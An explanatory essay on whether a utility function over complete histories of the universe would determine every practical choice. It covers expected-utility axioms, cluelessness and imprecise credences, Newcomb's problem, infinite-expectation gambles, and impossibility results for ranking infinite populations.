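# Whether a utility function over states of the universe would settle every question about what one should do

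## What does it mean for a utility function to settle what one should do?

Decision theory studies which option an agent, meaning anyone able to deliberate and act, ought to take given what that agent believes and values. One of its main tools is the utility function, which assigns real numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists use utility functions to model shoppers and investors, and the outcomes are usually things like baskets of goods or sums of money. Some philosophers and decision theorists instead take the outcomes to be entire universes, and they hold that an agent with a utility function over universes would have a definite answer to every question about what it should do.

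In its strongest form, the claim is that if an agent ranks every possible universe against every other, "what should I do?" becomes "which of my options leads to the highest-ranked universe?" The new question contains no moral vocabulary. To answer it, the agent predicts what would follow from each option and checks where the results fall in the ranking. The procedure is the same whether the agent is deciding about eating meat, having a child, or taking an umbrella. An agent who is unsure which universe an option would bring about has to average the values of the possible universes, weighted by their probability, and this requires a numerical value for each universe as well as a ranking.

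*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* calls this view "reductive utility" and argues against it. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and utility depends on nothing else. Once all the facts about a world are known, no further moral fact can be uncertain and still affect its utility. So if an agent cares about beauty or consciousness, and the description of the world lists only particles, the utility function itself has to identify beauty and consciousness from the particles.

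The ranking can still be much coarser than the descriptions. A contributor to the online discussion *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?* says that he does not care about the exact position of every molecule in his ice cream, and that a utility function may ignore nearly all the variables that describe a universe. An agent who ranks every universe will therefore be indifferent between a huge number of them.

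### States and histories

A "state of the universe" can mean a world state, which is a complete description of the universe at one time, or a world history, which is a complete description of everything that happens in a universe from beginning to end. The difference matters because much of what people care about does not show up in any final state.

Suppose Ana promises a dying friend that she will burn his diaries unread. In one history she keeps the promise. In another she reads the diaries before burning them and tells nobody. Suppose also that a thousand years later the two universes are exactly alike. Someone who thinks that promises to the dead matter will rank the first history above the second. A utility function over final states cannot represent this preference, because the final states are identical and so must get the same number. Adding up a separate score for each moment does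 not obviously help either, since the promise and the breach happen at different times and the breach is wrong because of how it relates to the promise.

A defender of ranking states might reply that people really mind the lasting effects of a broken promise, such as guilt, distrust or an unpleasant memory, which are all part of the present. That may be true of some people, and a ranking of states can capture the values of anyone who stops caring once those effects have gone. But others go on caring about the broken promise itself, and they may also care whether an athlete won a race fairly, or whether a life went from misery to happiness or the other way round. A claim about every possible agent must hold for these people too.

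If the laws of nature are deterministic in both directions of time, a complete final state fixes the whole past, and two different histories under the same laws could never end exactly alike. A function over states could then assign different values to Ana's two histories, but only by reconstructing the past from microscopic traces, so it would be ranking histories indirectly.

*Consequentialism in dynamic games* (2025) observes that game theorists who model games played over several moves assign utilities to "terminal histories", the complete records of play, and assume that those utilities govern what the players prefer. A ranking of universes must likewise rank histories if it is to settle every question about what one should do.

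### From preferences to numbers

A utility function is built from a preference relation, the set of an agent's comparisons of the form "this is at least as good as that". These comparisons define both preference and indifference. An agent prefers A to B if they rank A at least as high as B but don't rank B at least as high as A. They are indifferent if they rank each at least as high as the other.

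An agent's preferences form an ordering if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, the agent also ranks A at least as high as C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a standard argument for transitivity. Someone might rank B at least as high as A and C at least as high as B, yet prefer A to C. If they start with A, they should be willing to swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. They would then have A again but less money. Completeness is more controversial, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires it.

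For a finite set of options, a utility function can reproduce an agent's ordering exactly when the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Such a function is called ordinal because its numbers represent only the order of the options, so the values 1, 2, 3 are equivalent to 1, 2, 900. If the agent knew for certain which universe each option would lead to, an ordinal function would be all it needed.

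But when outcomes are uncertain, ranking them may not be enough to settle what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a coin flip between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 with a coin flip between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first flip looks better. If the 5 is changed to a 10, the four outcomes stay in the same order and the new numbers represent the agent's preferences just as well, but the second flip now averages 5 and looks better.

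John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in their 1944 book on game theory, got round the difficulty by having the agent rank gambles as well as outcomes. In their terminology a lottery is an option that yields various outcomes with stated probabilities, and the outcomes may themselves be lotteries. They imposed four axioms on preferences among lotteries:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
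2. Transitivity: whoever ranks lottery A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
3. Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
4. Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise, whatever C and p may be.

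Continuity implies that any outcome, however terrible, is worth risking for a modest gain if its chance is small enough. Many people think at first that death is an exception, and that they would refuse any gamble that sets their life against ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence rests on the thought that the agent will never get both A and C, so the chance of ending up with C instead should not affect how A compares with B.

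The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a function U from outcomes to real numbers such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Expected utility is the average of an option's possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it for an act A by a formula that amounts to

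EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o and P(o | A) is the probability of o given that the agent does A.

The proof is constructive, and it shows where the numbers come from. Take a finite list of outcomes and give the best one utility 1 and the worst utility 0. By continuity, each outcome in between has some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble giving the best with probability p and the worst otherwise. Let p be the outcome's utility. Now take any complicated lottery and replace each of its prizes with the matching gamble between best and worst. Independence guarantees that the agent does not mind the replacement. The lottery has collapsed into a single chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst, and this chance equals its expected utility. Of two lotteries treated in this way, the agent prefers the one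 with the greater chance of the best. (The theorem in this form covers finitely many outcomes; longer lists need further conditions.)

### A worked example

Let A be a history in which a sick friend recovers completely, B one in which she lives with a chronic illness, and C one in which she dies. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between B for certain and a treatment with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. If we set the utility of A at 1 and that of C at 0, the treatment has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Since he is indifferent between the treatment and B, the utility of B must also be 0.7.

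A doctor then offers him, on his friend's behalf, a different treatment, with a 60% chance of A and otherwise C. Its expected utility is 0.6, so he prefers B. If the chance were 80%, he would prefer the treatment. He doesn't have to consult his feelings about either figure, because the first comparison already determined both preferences.

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If he had given C the value 1 and A the value 5, B would get 3.8 and the 60% treatment 3.4, so B would still rank higher. The theorem determines the numbers only up to a choice of zero and unit, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The step from C to B is 70% of the step from C to A on both scales, because a change of scale preserves comparisons of differences. It doesn't preserve ratios of the utilities themselves, so it means nothing to call one outcome twice as good as another.

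A utility function is defined by preferences between gambles and then used to rank gambles, but it is still useful because a few preferences can determine many others. *Pinpointing Utility*, an essay on how to read such numbers, gives an example. Someone is indifferent between a tasty sandwich and a 1/500 chance of spending tomorrow as a whale, and also between the sandwich and a 30% chance of sun on a day that would otherwise be rainy. This person must then be indifferent between certain sun and a 1/150 chance of being a whale, a comparison they may never have considered.

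Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from preferences an agent already has and shows that, if they have the right form, the agent can write them down as a single function. It gives no reason to prefer a friend's recovery to her death. *Pinpointing Utility* quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern as saying that they had practically defined utility as the thing of which it is legitimate to take expectations. The claim that a utility function over states of the universe would settle what one should do starts from an agent who has written down such preferences for everything. Whether the agent ought to obey that function is a separate question.

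### Utility is neither pleasure nor welfare

The word "utility" is easily misunderstood because its meaning has changed. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook of decision theory, writers until the early twentieth century commonly used it to mean a psychological quantity, often the degree of pleasure and absence of pain. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the founders of modern utilitarianism, were sympathetic both to the view that pleasure is all that matters morally and to the view that pleasure is all that motivates people, so they had little reason to distinguish a measure of moral value from a measure of motivation.

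In the decision-theoretic sense, the utility of an outcome is the degree to which the agent wants it to come about, all things considered. Cravings, moral commitments, terror, love and the wish to be a certain kind of person all contribute, as do motives the agent is unaware of. The textbook's example is a soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save his comrades. The outcome in which they survive has the higher utility for him, although he fares much worse in it. Some hedonist psychologists would deny that anyone knowingly makes such a choice. They may be right, but they would need evidence about human beings, which a definition of "utility" cannot provide.

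An act's high utility does not show that the act is sensible either. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a person in an abusive relationship whose partner has manipulated her into wanting, above all, to please him. Acts that hurt and degrade her may well maximize her expected utility. One can still think she should not do them, because she should have different desires.

Utilitarianism, in its usual modern form, is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. This amounts to a proposal about which utility function to have, namely the one that assigns each history the sum of everyone's welfare. An egoist's function counts only the egoist's own welfare. Ana's may rank histories in which she keeps her word above happier ones in which she breaks it. All three can satisfy the axioms, so an argument for utilitarianism has to rest on something other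 than the axioms.

The utilitarian sum also requires information that the theorem does not supply. Two people may both prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If both are also indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, their utility functions agree exactly. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one of them may love the prospect of Cardiff while the other finds it only the least bad of three poor options. Their preferences among gambles do not show how to add one person's utilities to the other's.

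The economist John Harsanyi nevertheless tried to derive utilitarianism from theorems about von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that he had at most shown overall good to be a linear sum of such utilities, and had not connected them with well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" has no precise quantitative meaning of its own against which the utilities could be checked. Her defence concerns how to assign numbers to a person's good, so it does not resolve the case of the soldier, who wants something other than his own good.

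### Three complaints about should-questions

People who doubt that a question such as "Should Ana read the diaries?" has an answer may mean different things. They may think it has no answer because Ana's values and all the facts together leave it open, that it has an answer nobody knows, or that the answer for Ana differs from the answer for someone else in her position.

The claim that a utility function settles what one should do means that the question is determinate, meaning that it has a definite answer whether or not anyone knows it. If Ana has a utility function over all histories, and probabilities for what would follow from each of her options, then each option has an expected utility. If she has a finite number of options, at least one has the highest expected utility. Two may tie, but "either will do" is also a definite answer.

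A utility function could settle what Ana should do without her knowing the answer. In chess, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, given perfect play, but nobody has proved which of these the opening position is. Ana might similarly be unable to work out what her function implies, or have little idea what her function is. The expected utility formula includes her uncertainty about events as probabilities, so she can have a best option without knowing what will happen, but it does not include her uncertainty about her own values.

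The claim also does not imply that people will agree about what to do. Suppose Ana's brother has a utility function that gives no weight to promises to the dead and some weight to a good read. He should then read the diaries according to his function, although Ana should not according to hers. These verdicts do not contradict each other, since each is about what ranks highest for a particular agent. A moral realist, who holds that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, may say that one of the siblings has the wrong function. But the realist needs a separate argument for this, because both functions are complete and each yields a definite answer.

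## What else has to be fixed before the function gives an answer?

A complete utility function ranks histories, but people can only choose acts. Ana can burn the diaries or open them, and what happens afterwards depends on things she does not know and cannot control. To choose using her ranking, she also needs beliefs about what each act would lead to and a rule for combining those beliefs with the ranking. Even then, there may be no best option.

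### Beliefs

In *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, Jackson (1991) described a doctor, Jill, whose patient John has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

Let a complete cure have utility 1, partial relief 0.9 and death 0. If Jill thinks B and C equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A has 0.9, so she should prescribe A.

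But whichever of B and C is the cure, John would do better on that drug than on A. Many philosophers therefore distinguish two senses of "should". Jill objectively should do whatever would in fact turn out best, which is to prescribe the curative drug. What she subjectively should do depends on her credences (her degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities), and here it is to prescribe A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* adds a "prospective" sense, which depends on what her evidence supports. It differs from the subjective sense if Jill has misjudged the evidence.

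Jill has to consider how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. So she subjectively shouldn't always choose the option most likely to be objectively right. In the example, she subjectively should choose A, even though A has no chance of being objectively right and B has a 50% chance.

The question "which of my options leads to the highest-ranked universe?" is about what an agent objectively should do. A utility function and the facts are enough to answer it, provided there are facts about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, assumes determinism so that there are such facts. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks that objective consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, has dubious foundations because it takes such facts for granted.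 Even if they exist, Jill has no way to find the answer, so she cannot act on it.

Suppose a colleague with the same values as Jill has seen a laboratory report and is 95% sure that B is the cure. For him B has an expected utility of 0.95, so he should prescribe it. The two doctors should therefore act differently, even though they share a utility function. This does little to weaken the claim, since no defender thought a doctor could work out which pill is poisonous from values alone. The defender can say that a utility function settles what to do for anyone who also has credences. But those credences must then be definite enough to yield an answer.

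### Imprecise credences

A bet has a utility of 1 if some event happens and −1 if it doesn't, and declining has a utility of 0. If the agent's credence in the event is p, the bet has an expected utility of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If the agent can say only that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected utility lies somewhere between −0.2 and 0.2, and it is unclear whether the agent should accept.

There are two ways to understand this. The agent may have an exact credence and be unable to identify it by introspection, in which case there is an answer that the agent doesn't know. Or the evidence may not support any exact figure, and then there is nothing more to know. Philosophers who take the latter view represent the agent's state of mind by a set of probability functions, and they need a rule for choosing with a set. Greaves compares three:

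- On the liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some single alternative has a higher expected utility according to every function in the set. The agent may accept or decline.
- On the restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no alternative has a higher expected utility according to any function in the set. Neither accepting nor declining is permissible.
- On the supervaluational rule, a verdict holds determinately only if all the functions agree on it. It is indeterminate whether the agent may accept.

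A cautious agent might instead compare the lowest expected utility of each option, and would decline, since −0.2 is less than 0. The agent's values and beliefs are the same in all four cases.

This problem affects ordinary acts as well as strange bets. James Lenman argued in 2000 that people have almost no idea what most of the consequences of their acts will be, which philosophers now call "cluelessness". Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which affects when some of them conceive and therefore which children they have. Everything those children do is then partly a consequence of helping the old lady. The number of people affected grows over time, so the effects don't fade. They are also unlikely to cancel out. If each effect raises or lowers the total value by the same amount at random, the typical size of the net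 change after n effects grows in proportion to the square root of n. So we can hardly be more than 50% confident that helping her is objectively better than walking past.

Greaves argues that cases like this pose no problem for the subjective "should". For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does, so the two stories make no difference to which act has the higher expected value.

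This argument uses a principle of indifference, which assigns equal credence to possibilities when no evidence favours one over another. The principle leads to contradictions if applied without restriction. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a credence of 1/2, while listing the colours separately gives it much less. Greaves admits that philosophers don't know exactly how to restrict the principle, but she thinks it clearly applies in the case of the old lady. An online essay, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that the principle isn't needed, because our ignorance of the long run gives us no reason against saving a child. Cowen (2006), in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, holds that some short-run benefits are large enough to pursue even when estimates of the long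 run have a very high variance.

Greaves thinks that other choices are harder. Charities that hand out bednets prevent children from dying of malaria, and this also changes the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are of different kinds, with no obvious way to weigh them, so they don't pair off like the stories about the dictator. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that if the liberal rule is right, our ignorance of indirect effects is in tension with many of the priorities of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money.

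Sometimes we haven't even thought of the relevant possibilities. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument*, argues that this "unawareness" leaves us with no impartial altruistic justification for preferring any act to any other. To justify such a preference, he says, we must expect that an idealized version of ourselves would judge the total consequences of one act to be better, and he thinks our understanding of those consequences is too coarse for us to expect this. He doesn't conclude that nothing matters, since compassion and rules against dishonesty could still guide people. But the argument is a problem for any utility function that gives most of its weight to the welfare of everyone who will ever live.

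One response is to pick a number anyway. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, sees no false precision in giving a sharp best guess while admitting deep uncertainty about it. DiGiovanni replies that any exact expected value would be arbitrary. A defender of the claim about utility functions could accept the arbitrariness. On the orthodox view that Greaves describes, a rational agent settles on some credences by whatever means, and the expected values follow. Every question then has a definite answer for that agent, but the answer may depend on a number the agent could just as reasonably have set higher or lower. Greaves also observes that choosing a job or a degree course involves similarly inconclusive arguments, and few people feel paralysed by those choices.

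*Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Aldred 2026) reports that an August 2026 essay competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument drew 76 entries. The winning entry accepted imprecise credences but argued that they still rule out some acts. To illustrate this with the bet above, suppose the agent must bet on the event, bet against it, or pay 0.1 to avoid betting. If p is 0.4, betting on the event is worse than paying, and if p is 0.6, betting against it is worse than paying. Neither bet is better than paying for every p in the range, so the liberal rule permits the agent to pay. But for any given p, at least one of the bets is better than paying. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets has an expected utility of 0 for every p, which is better than paying 0.1, so the agent should prefer the coin toss. One judge admired the argument but doubted that it would help much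 in practice, since an act that is best under one probability function may be terrible under another.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that under the liberal rule a preference can vanish if just one function in the set gives a different ranking. He proposed that preferences come in degrees. One of his measures is the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges, divided by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. If p lay between 0.45 and 0.65, the bet would be worth between −0.1 and 0.3. That range has a midpoint of 0.1 and a half-width of 0.2, so the agent's preference for betting over declining would have degree 0.5.

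The judges said that the entries had not significantly changed their minds, and they withheld a further prize of up to $50,000. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, and the other two, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, have both written papers on cluelessness. Their verdict is therefore weak evidence that the argument has no good answer. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), which DiGiovanni also co-wrote, explores rules under which an agent sets aside the consequences they are clueless about and decides based on the rest. An agent who adopts such a rule has added something to their utility function, since the function itself gives every consequence its full weight.

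### The decision rule

Even agents with exact credences have to decide how to combine them with their utilities. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor who is right 99% of the time offers you two boxes. You can see $1,000 in one, and the other is opaque. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one, which contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take it alone and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. The predictor has already made the prediction and left. Assume that your utility is proportional to the money you get.

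According to evidential decision theory, you should evaluate each option by what you would expect to happen given that you choose it. If you take only the opaque box, the prediction was probably correct, so your expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you take both boxes, they are 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so the theory implies that you should take only the opaque box.

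According to causal decision theory, only the effects of your choice should count, and nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box. If your credence that it contains the million is q, taking it alone gives you an expected $1,000,000q, and taking both gives you $1,000,000q + $1,000. So on this theory you should take both boxes, whatever q is.

The expected utility formula in the previous section used P(o | A), the probability of an outcome given an act. If this is an ordinary conditional probability, the formula is that of evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists replace P(o | A) with the probability that the act would bring about the outcome. The two probabilities are the same in most decisions, which is why the formula looked neutral between the two theories.

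Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, and people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards people who are disposed to choose badly. Whatever the prediction was, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one.

Jackson's case shows that an act can be right even though it is certain not to be objectively best. This may seem to help the evidential theorist, but Jill chose the safe drug, A, because she did not know which drug was best. In Newcomb's problem, you know that taking both boxes gets you more, whatever the opaque box contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as natural to think that people who are sure what they objectively ought to do also subjectively ought to do it. This principle needs some qualification, since Jill is right to prescribe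 A even though she is sure that she objectively ought not to. Evidential theorists have to explain why Newcomb's problem is another exception.

Causal theorists have another example, in which a gene causes both a craving for cigarettes and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Someone who enjoys smoking then has no reason to give it up. Evidential decision theory seems to imply that they should, because smoking would be evidence of having the gene. Some evidential theorists reply that smokers can already feel the craving, so smoking gives them no further evidence about the gene.

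More information about your values would not settle the dispute. Both sides agree that you prefer $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, $1,000,000 to $1,000, and $1,000 to nothing. Even if you cared which decision theory you followed and ranked histories partly on that basis, you would still need a decision theory to act on the ranking. A defender of the claim therefore has to add a decision rule to the utility function and the credences. If one rule is correct, Newcomb's problem has an answer, though philosophers disagree about what it is. If no rule is correct independently of what agents adopt, the problem has no answer for an agent who has not adopted one.

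### Gambles with no finite expected utility

In the St. Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss n, the prize has utility 2ⁿ. There is a 1/2 chance of winning 2, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible prizes contributes 1 to the expected utility, so the expected utility is infinite. An agent who maximizes expected utility would give up any certain prize of finite utility to play, although every prize in the gamble is finite and half the time the prize is only 2. Saying that extra money matters less to the rich doesn't avoid this result, because the prizes are measured in utility rather than dollars.

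A second gamble that pays 1 more than this one, however the coin lands, is obviously better, but both have infinite expected utility. Comparing the prizes toss by toss can fix this. Infinite expected utility also makes a one-in-a-million chance of playing worth as much as playing for certain, and makes any chance of playing, however small, better than any ordinary prize. These results are harder to justify, and the second violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom.

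In the Pasadena gamble, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, you toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, you win 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and lose the same amount if n is even. The contributions to the expected utility are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. If you add them in this order, you get about 0.69. If you take one gain and then two losses each time, starting with 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8, you get about 0.35. With other orders you can get any total you like. The order of the tosses doesn't settle which total is right, because a gamble is only a list of prizes and their probabilities, and another device could offer the same list in a different order. So the Pasadena gamble has no expected utility.

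If Ana has even a tiny credence that burning the diaries will somehow lead to a Pasadena gamble, then burning them has no expected utility either. A defender might reply that nobody will ever offer anyone these gambles, but it may be hard to be completely certain of this.

The standard solution is to require bounded utilities, which means that all utilities lie between two fixed numbers. The prizes in the two gambles then cannot exist, and every gamble has a finite expected utility that doesn't depend on the order of addition. This is quite natural for money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would be reasonable to prefer a certain million dollars to a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a blank cheque.

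It is less natural for saving lives. Suppose that saving n lives has a utility of n/(n + 1,000). Saving 99,000 people is then worth 0.99, and saving any number of people is worth less than 1. Someone with this utility function would rather save 99,000 people for certain than have a 99% chance of saving eight billion. Any bounded utility function that always ranks saving more lives higher eventually leads to a preference like this. Such a function also implies that saving one person matters less if you have already saved many others, which is hard to justify to that person.

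Unbounded utilities have a different problem, which is that an agent who has them will give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many find it absurd, but there is an argument for it. Suppose you can either benefit one person, chosen at random from n people, or take a 1/n chance of giving all n a slightly larger benefit. Each person has a 1/n chance of benefiting either way, but the benefit is larger under the second option. So the second option gives everyone a better prospect, even if n is so large that it will almost certainly help nobody.

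Another suggestion is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a billion. But a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster can be divided into many more specific chances, each less than one in a billion, so whether the agent ignores it may depend on how they describe it. Bounding the utility function avoids this problem. But an agent whose function is unbounded would have to change their values to adopt a bounded one, and the original claim was about the values they already have. Infinite populations, discussed in the next section, make it difficult even to rank outcomes.

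### A choice with no best option

Bounded utilities do not guarantee that there is a best option. Suppose an immortal woman has a button she can press once, on any day. If she presses it on day n, she gets a utility of 1 − 1/n, so pressing it on day 2 gives her 0.5 and pressing it on day 10 gives her 0.9. If she never presses it, she gets 0. She knows what each option will bring, and the utilities all lie between 0 and 1. But there is no best day to press the button, since the next day is always better, and never pressing it is as bad as pressing it on day 1. Every option is therefore worse than some other option, rather than tied for best.

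If she decides each morning whether to press the button today or tomorrow, she will always choose tomorrow, so she will never press it and will get 0.

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* discusses a similar problem, the procrastination paradox, in which pressing the button is worth 1 on any day and never pressing it is worth 0, so every day is tied for best. Someone who is confident each day that she will press the button tomorrow has no reason to press it today, and so may never press it. She can avoid this by committing to a particular day, such as day 5. That doesn't solve the original problem, because committing to day 6 would have been better.

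The claim that a utility function would answer every question about what to do has to hold for immortal agents too, even though real people are mortal. If the woman were mortal, she would have a best day to press the button. If she had only 1,000 days, it would be the last of them. If she had a 2% chance of dying each night, it would be day 8, because from then on the risk of waiting another night is greater than the gain.

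Another reply is that she should settle for something good enough. If she presses the button on day 1,000, no other choice could have raised her utility by 0.001 or more. This is sensible advice, but her utility function does not specify how close to 1 is close enough. She needs another rule for that, and two people with the same utility function might adopt different rules.

### Answers that exist but are out of reach

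The button problem has no best day to discover, but in chess at least one first move is best against perfect play. In principle, one could find it by listing every position in which the game is over, marking each as a win, a loss or a draw, and working backwards through all the others to the opening. But there are roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A computer that dealt with a trillion of them every second would take more than 10²⁴ years, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. So someone who cares only about the result of the game has a complete utility function and knows all the rules, but has no way to work out which first move is best.

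Defenders can distinguish this kind of ignorance from cases where no answer exists. Their claim requires only that an answer exist, so it can still be true if Jill doesn't know which drug is the cure, an agent can't identify their own credence, or a chess player can't calculate far enough. But the utility function doesn't settle what to do when the evidence supports no exact credence, a gamble has no expected utility, or there is no best day to press a button. Defenders then have to add something to the utility function or admit that the claim has exceptions.

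An answer is little use to someone who has to act if nobody can find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a criterion of right, which determines what an agent ought to do, from a decision procedure, a method for deciding. Maximizing expected utility could be the correct criterion even if trying to calculate expected utilities were a terrible procedure. Chess players rely on rules of thumb and learn which ones work by playing many games, but nobody gets such feedback about the effects their acts will have in a thousand years.

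For some questions, no method always works, not even a slow one. Suppose a bet pays 1 if a computer program eventually stops and nothing if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. But each program either stops or doesn't, so there is still a fact about whether the bet pays. The immortal woman's button is similar in one respect, because someone watching her could learn that she had pressed it, but no finite amount of watching would show that she never will.

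It is also hard to say what people subjectively should do when they can't work something out. Suppose someone offers Ana a bet on whether White can force a win from the opening position in chess. The answer follows logically from the rules, and the standard axioms of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1. So if Ana's credences satisfied the axioms, she would already be certain of the answer, but in fact she has no idea what it is. Objectively, she should bet on whichever answer is true. To say what she subjectively should do, we need a theory of credences for people who cannot see everything that follows from what they know, and the usual axioms do not provide one.

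## Can a utility function rank whole universes?

For some agents, no ranking of complete histories fits what they care about. A universe might contain infinitely many people, and no utility function can be both benevolent and impartial towards all of them. People also value things like friendship and fairness, whereas physicists describe a universe in terms of fields and particles.

### Evens and Fours

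Suppose two universes contain the same people, one for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the first, Evens, the people at even numbers have a welfare of 1 and everyone else has 0. In the second, Fours, only the people at 4, 8, 12 and so on have 1, and everyone else has 0. Evens is better for the people at 2, 6, 10 and so on, and worse for nobody, so it seems that anyone who cares about people's welfare should prefer Evens.

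But each world has infinitely many people with a welfare of 1 and infinitely many with 0. We can therefore turn Evens into Fours just by moving people. Each person at an even number moves to double that number, so 2 goes to 4 and 4 goes to 8. The odd-numbered people fill the remaining places in order, so 1 stays at 1, 3 goes to 2, 5 goes to 3, and 7 goes to 5. Everyone still has their own place, and no place is empty. An agent who doesn't care who is where must therefore be indifferent between Evens and Fours.

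The argument for preferring Evens relies on strong Pareto, the principle that one world is better than another if it is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. The argument for indifference relies on full anonymity, the principle that rearranging people never makes a world better or worse. When the population is infinite, no ranking satisfies both principles, even if it assigns no numbers to worlds and leaves other pairs of worlds unranked. In a finite population the principles do not conflict, because rearranging people leaves the total unchanged.

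Most economists who work on the problem keep strong Pareto and weaken the other principle to finite anonymity, the principle that rearranging any finite number of people makes no difference. Turning Evens into Fours requires moving infinitely many people, so an agent who accepts finite anonymity can prefer Evens. These economists usually consider successive generations rather than individuals, and they call the infinite list of welfare levels a utility stream.

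### Numbers, orderings and descriptions

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no function from utility streams to real numbers satisfies both strong Pareto and the weaker principle of finite anonymity, even if the only possible welfare levels are 0 and 1.

One way to prove this is to start by labeling each person with a different fraction between 0 and 1, using every fraction once. We can do this because the fractions can be listed in a sequence. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let W(r) be the world in which everyone whose label is less than r has welfare 1 and everyone else has welfare 0. Let W⁺(r) be the same world with one more person at 1. By strong Pareto, W⁺(r) is better than W(r), so a function of the required kind gives it a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two numbers.

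Let s be a larger real number. Infinitely many people have labels between r and s, and they all have 1 in W(s) and 0 in W(r). By finite anonymity, we can swap the extra person in W⁺(r) with one of these people without changing the world's value. W(s) is then better than W⁺(r) for the rest of these people and worse for nobody, so the function must give W(s) a higher number than W⁺(r). The gaps for different real numbers therefore never overlap. Since each gap contains a fraction, there must be at least as many fractions as there are real numbers between 0 and 1. But Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers in that range than there are fractions, so the function cannot exist.

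An agent who accepts both principles therefore has no utility function over all these worlds, and so cannot rank every gamble over them by expected utility. The agent might still have a complete ranking of the worlds, because some complete and transitive rankings of infinitely many options cannot be represented by a utility function. That ranking would be enough to choose between acts if the agent knew for certain which world each act would lead to.

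Svensson (1980) proved in *Equity Among Generations* that such a ranking exists, and Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, sketches the argument. It starts from the two principles, under which one world is better than another if, after we rearrange finitely many of its people, it is better for someone and worse for nobody. This leaves many pairs unranked, but a lemma that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930 guarantees that such a partial ranking has a complete extension, which ranks every pair and keeps all the original comparisons.

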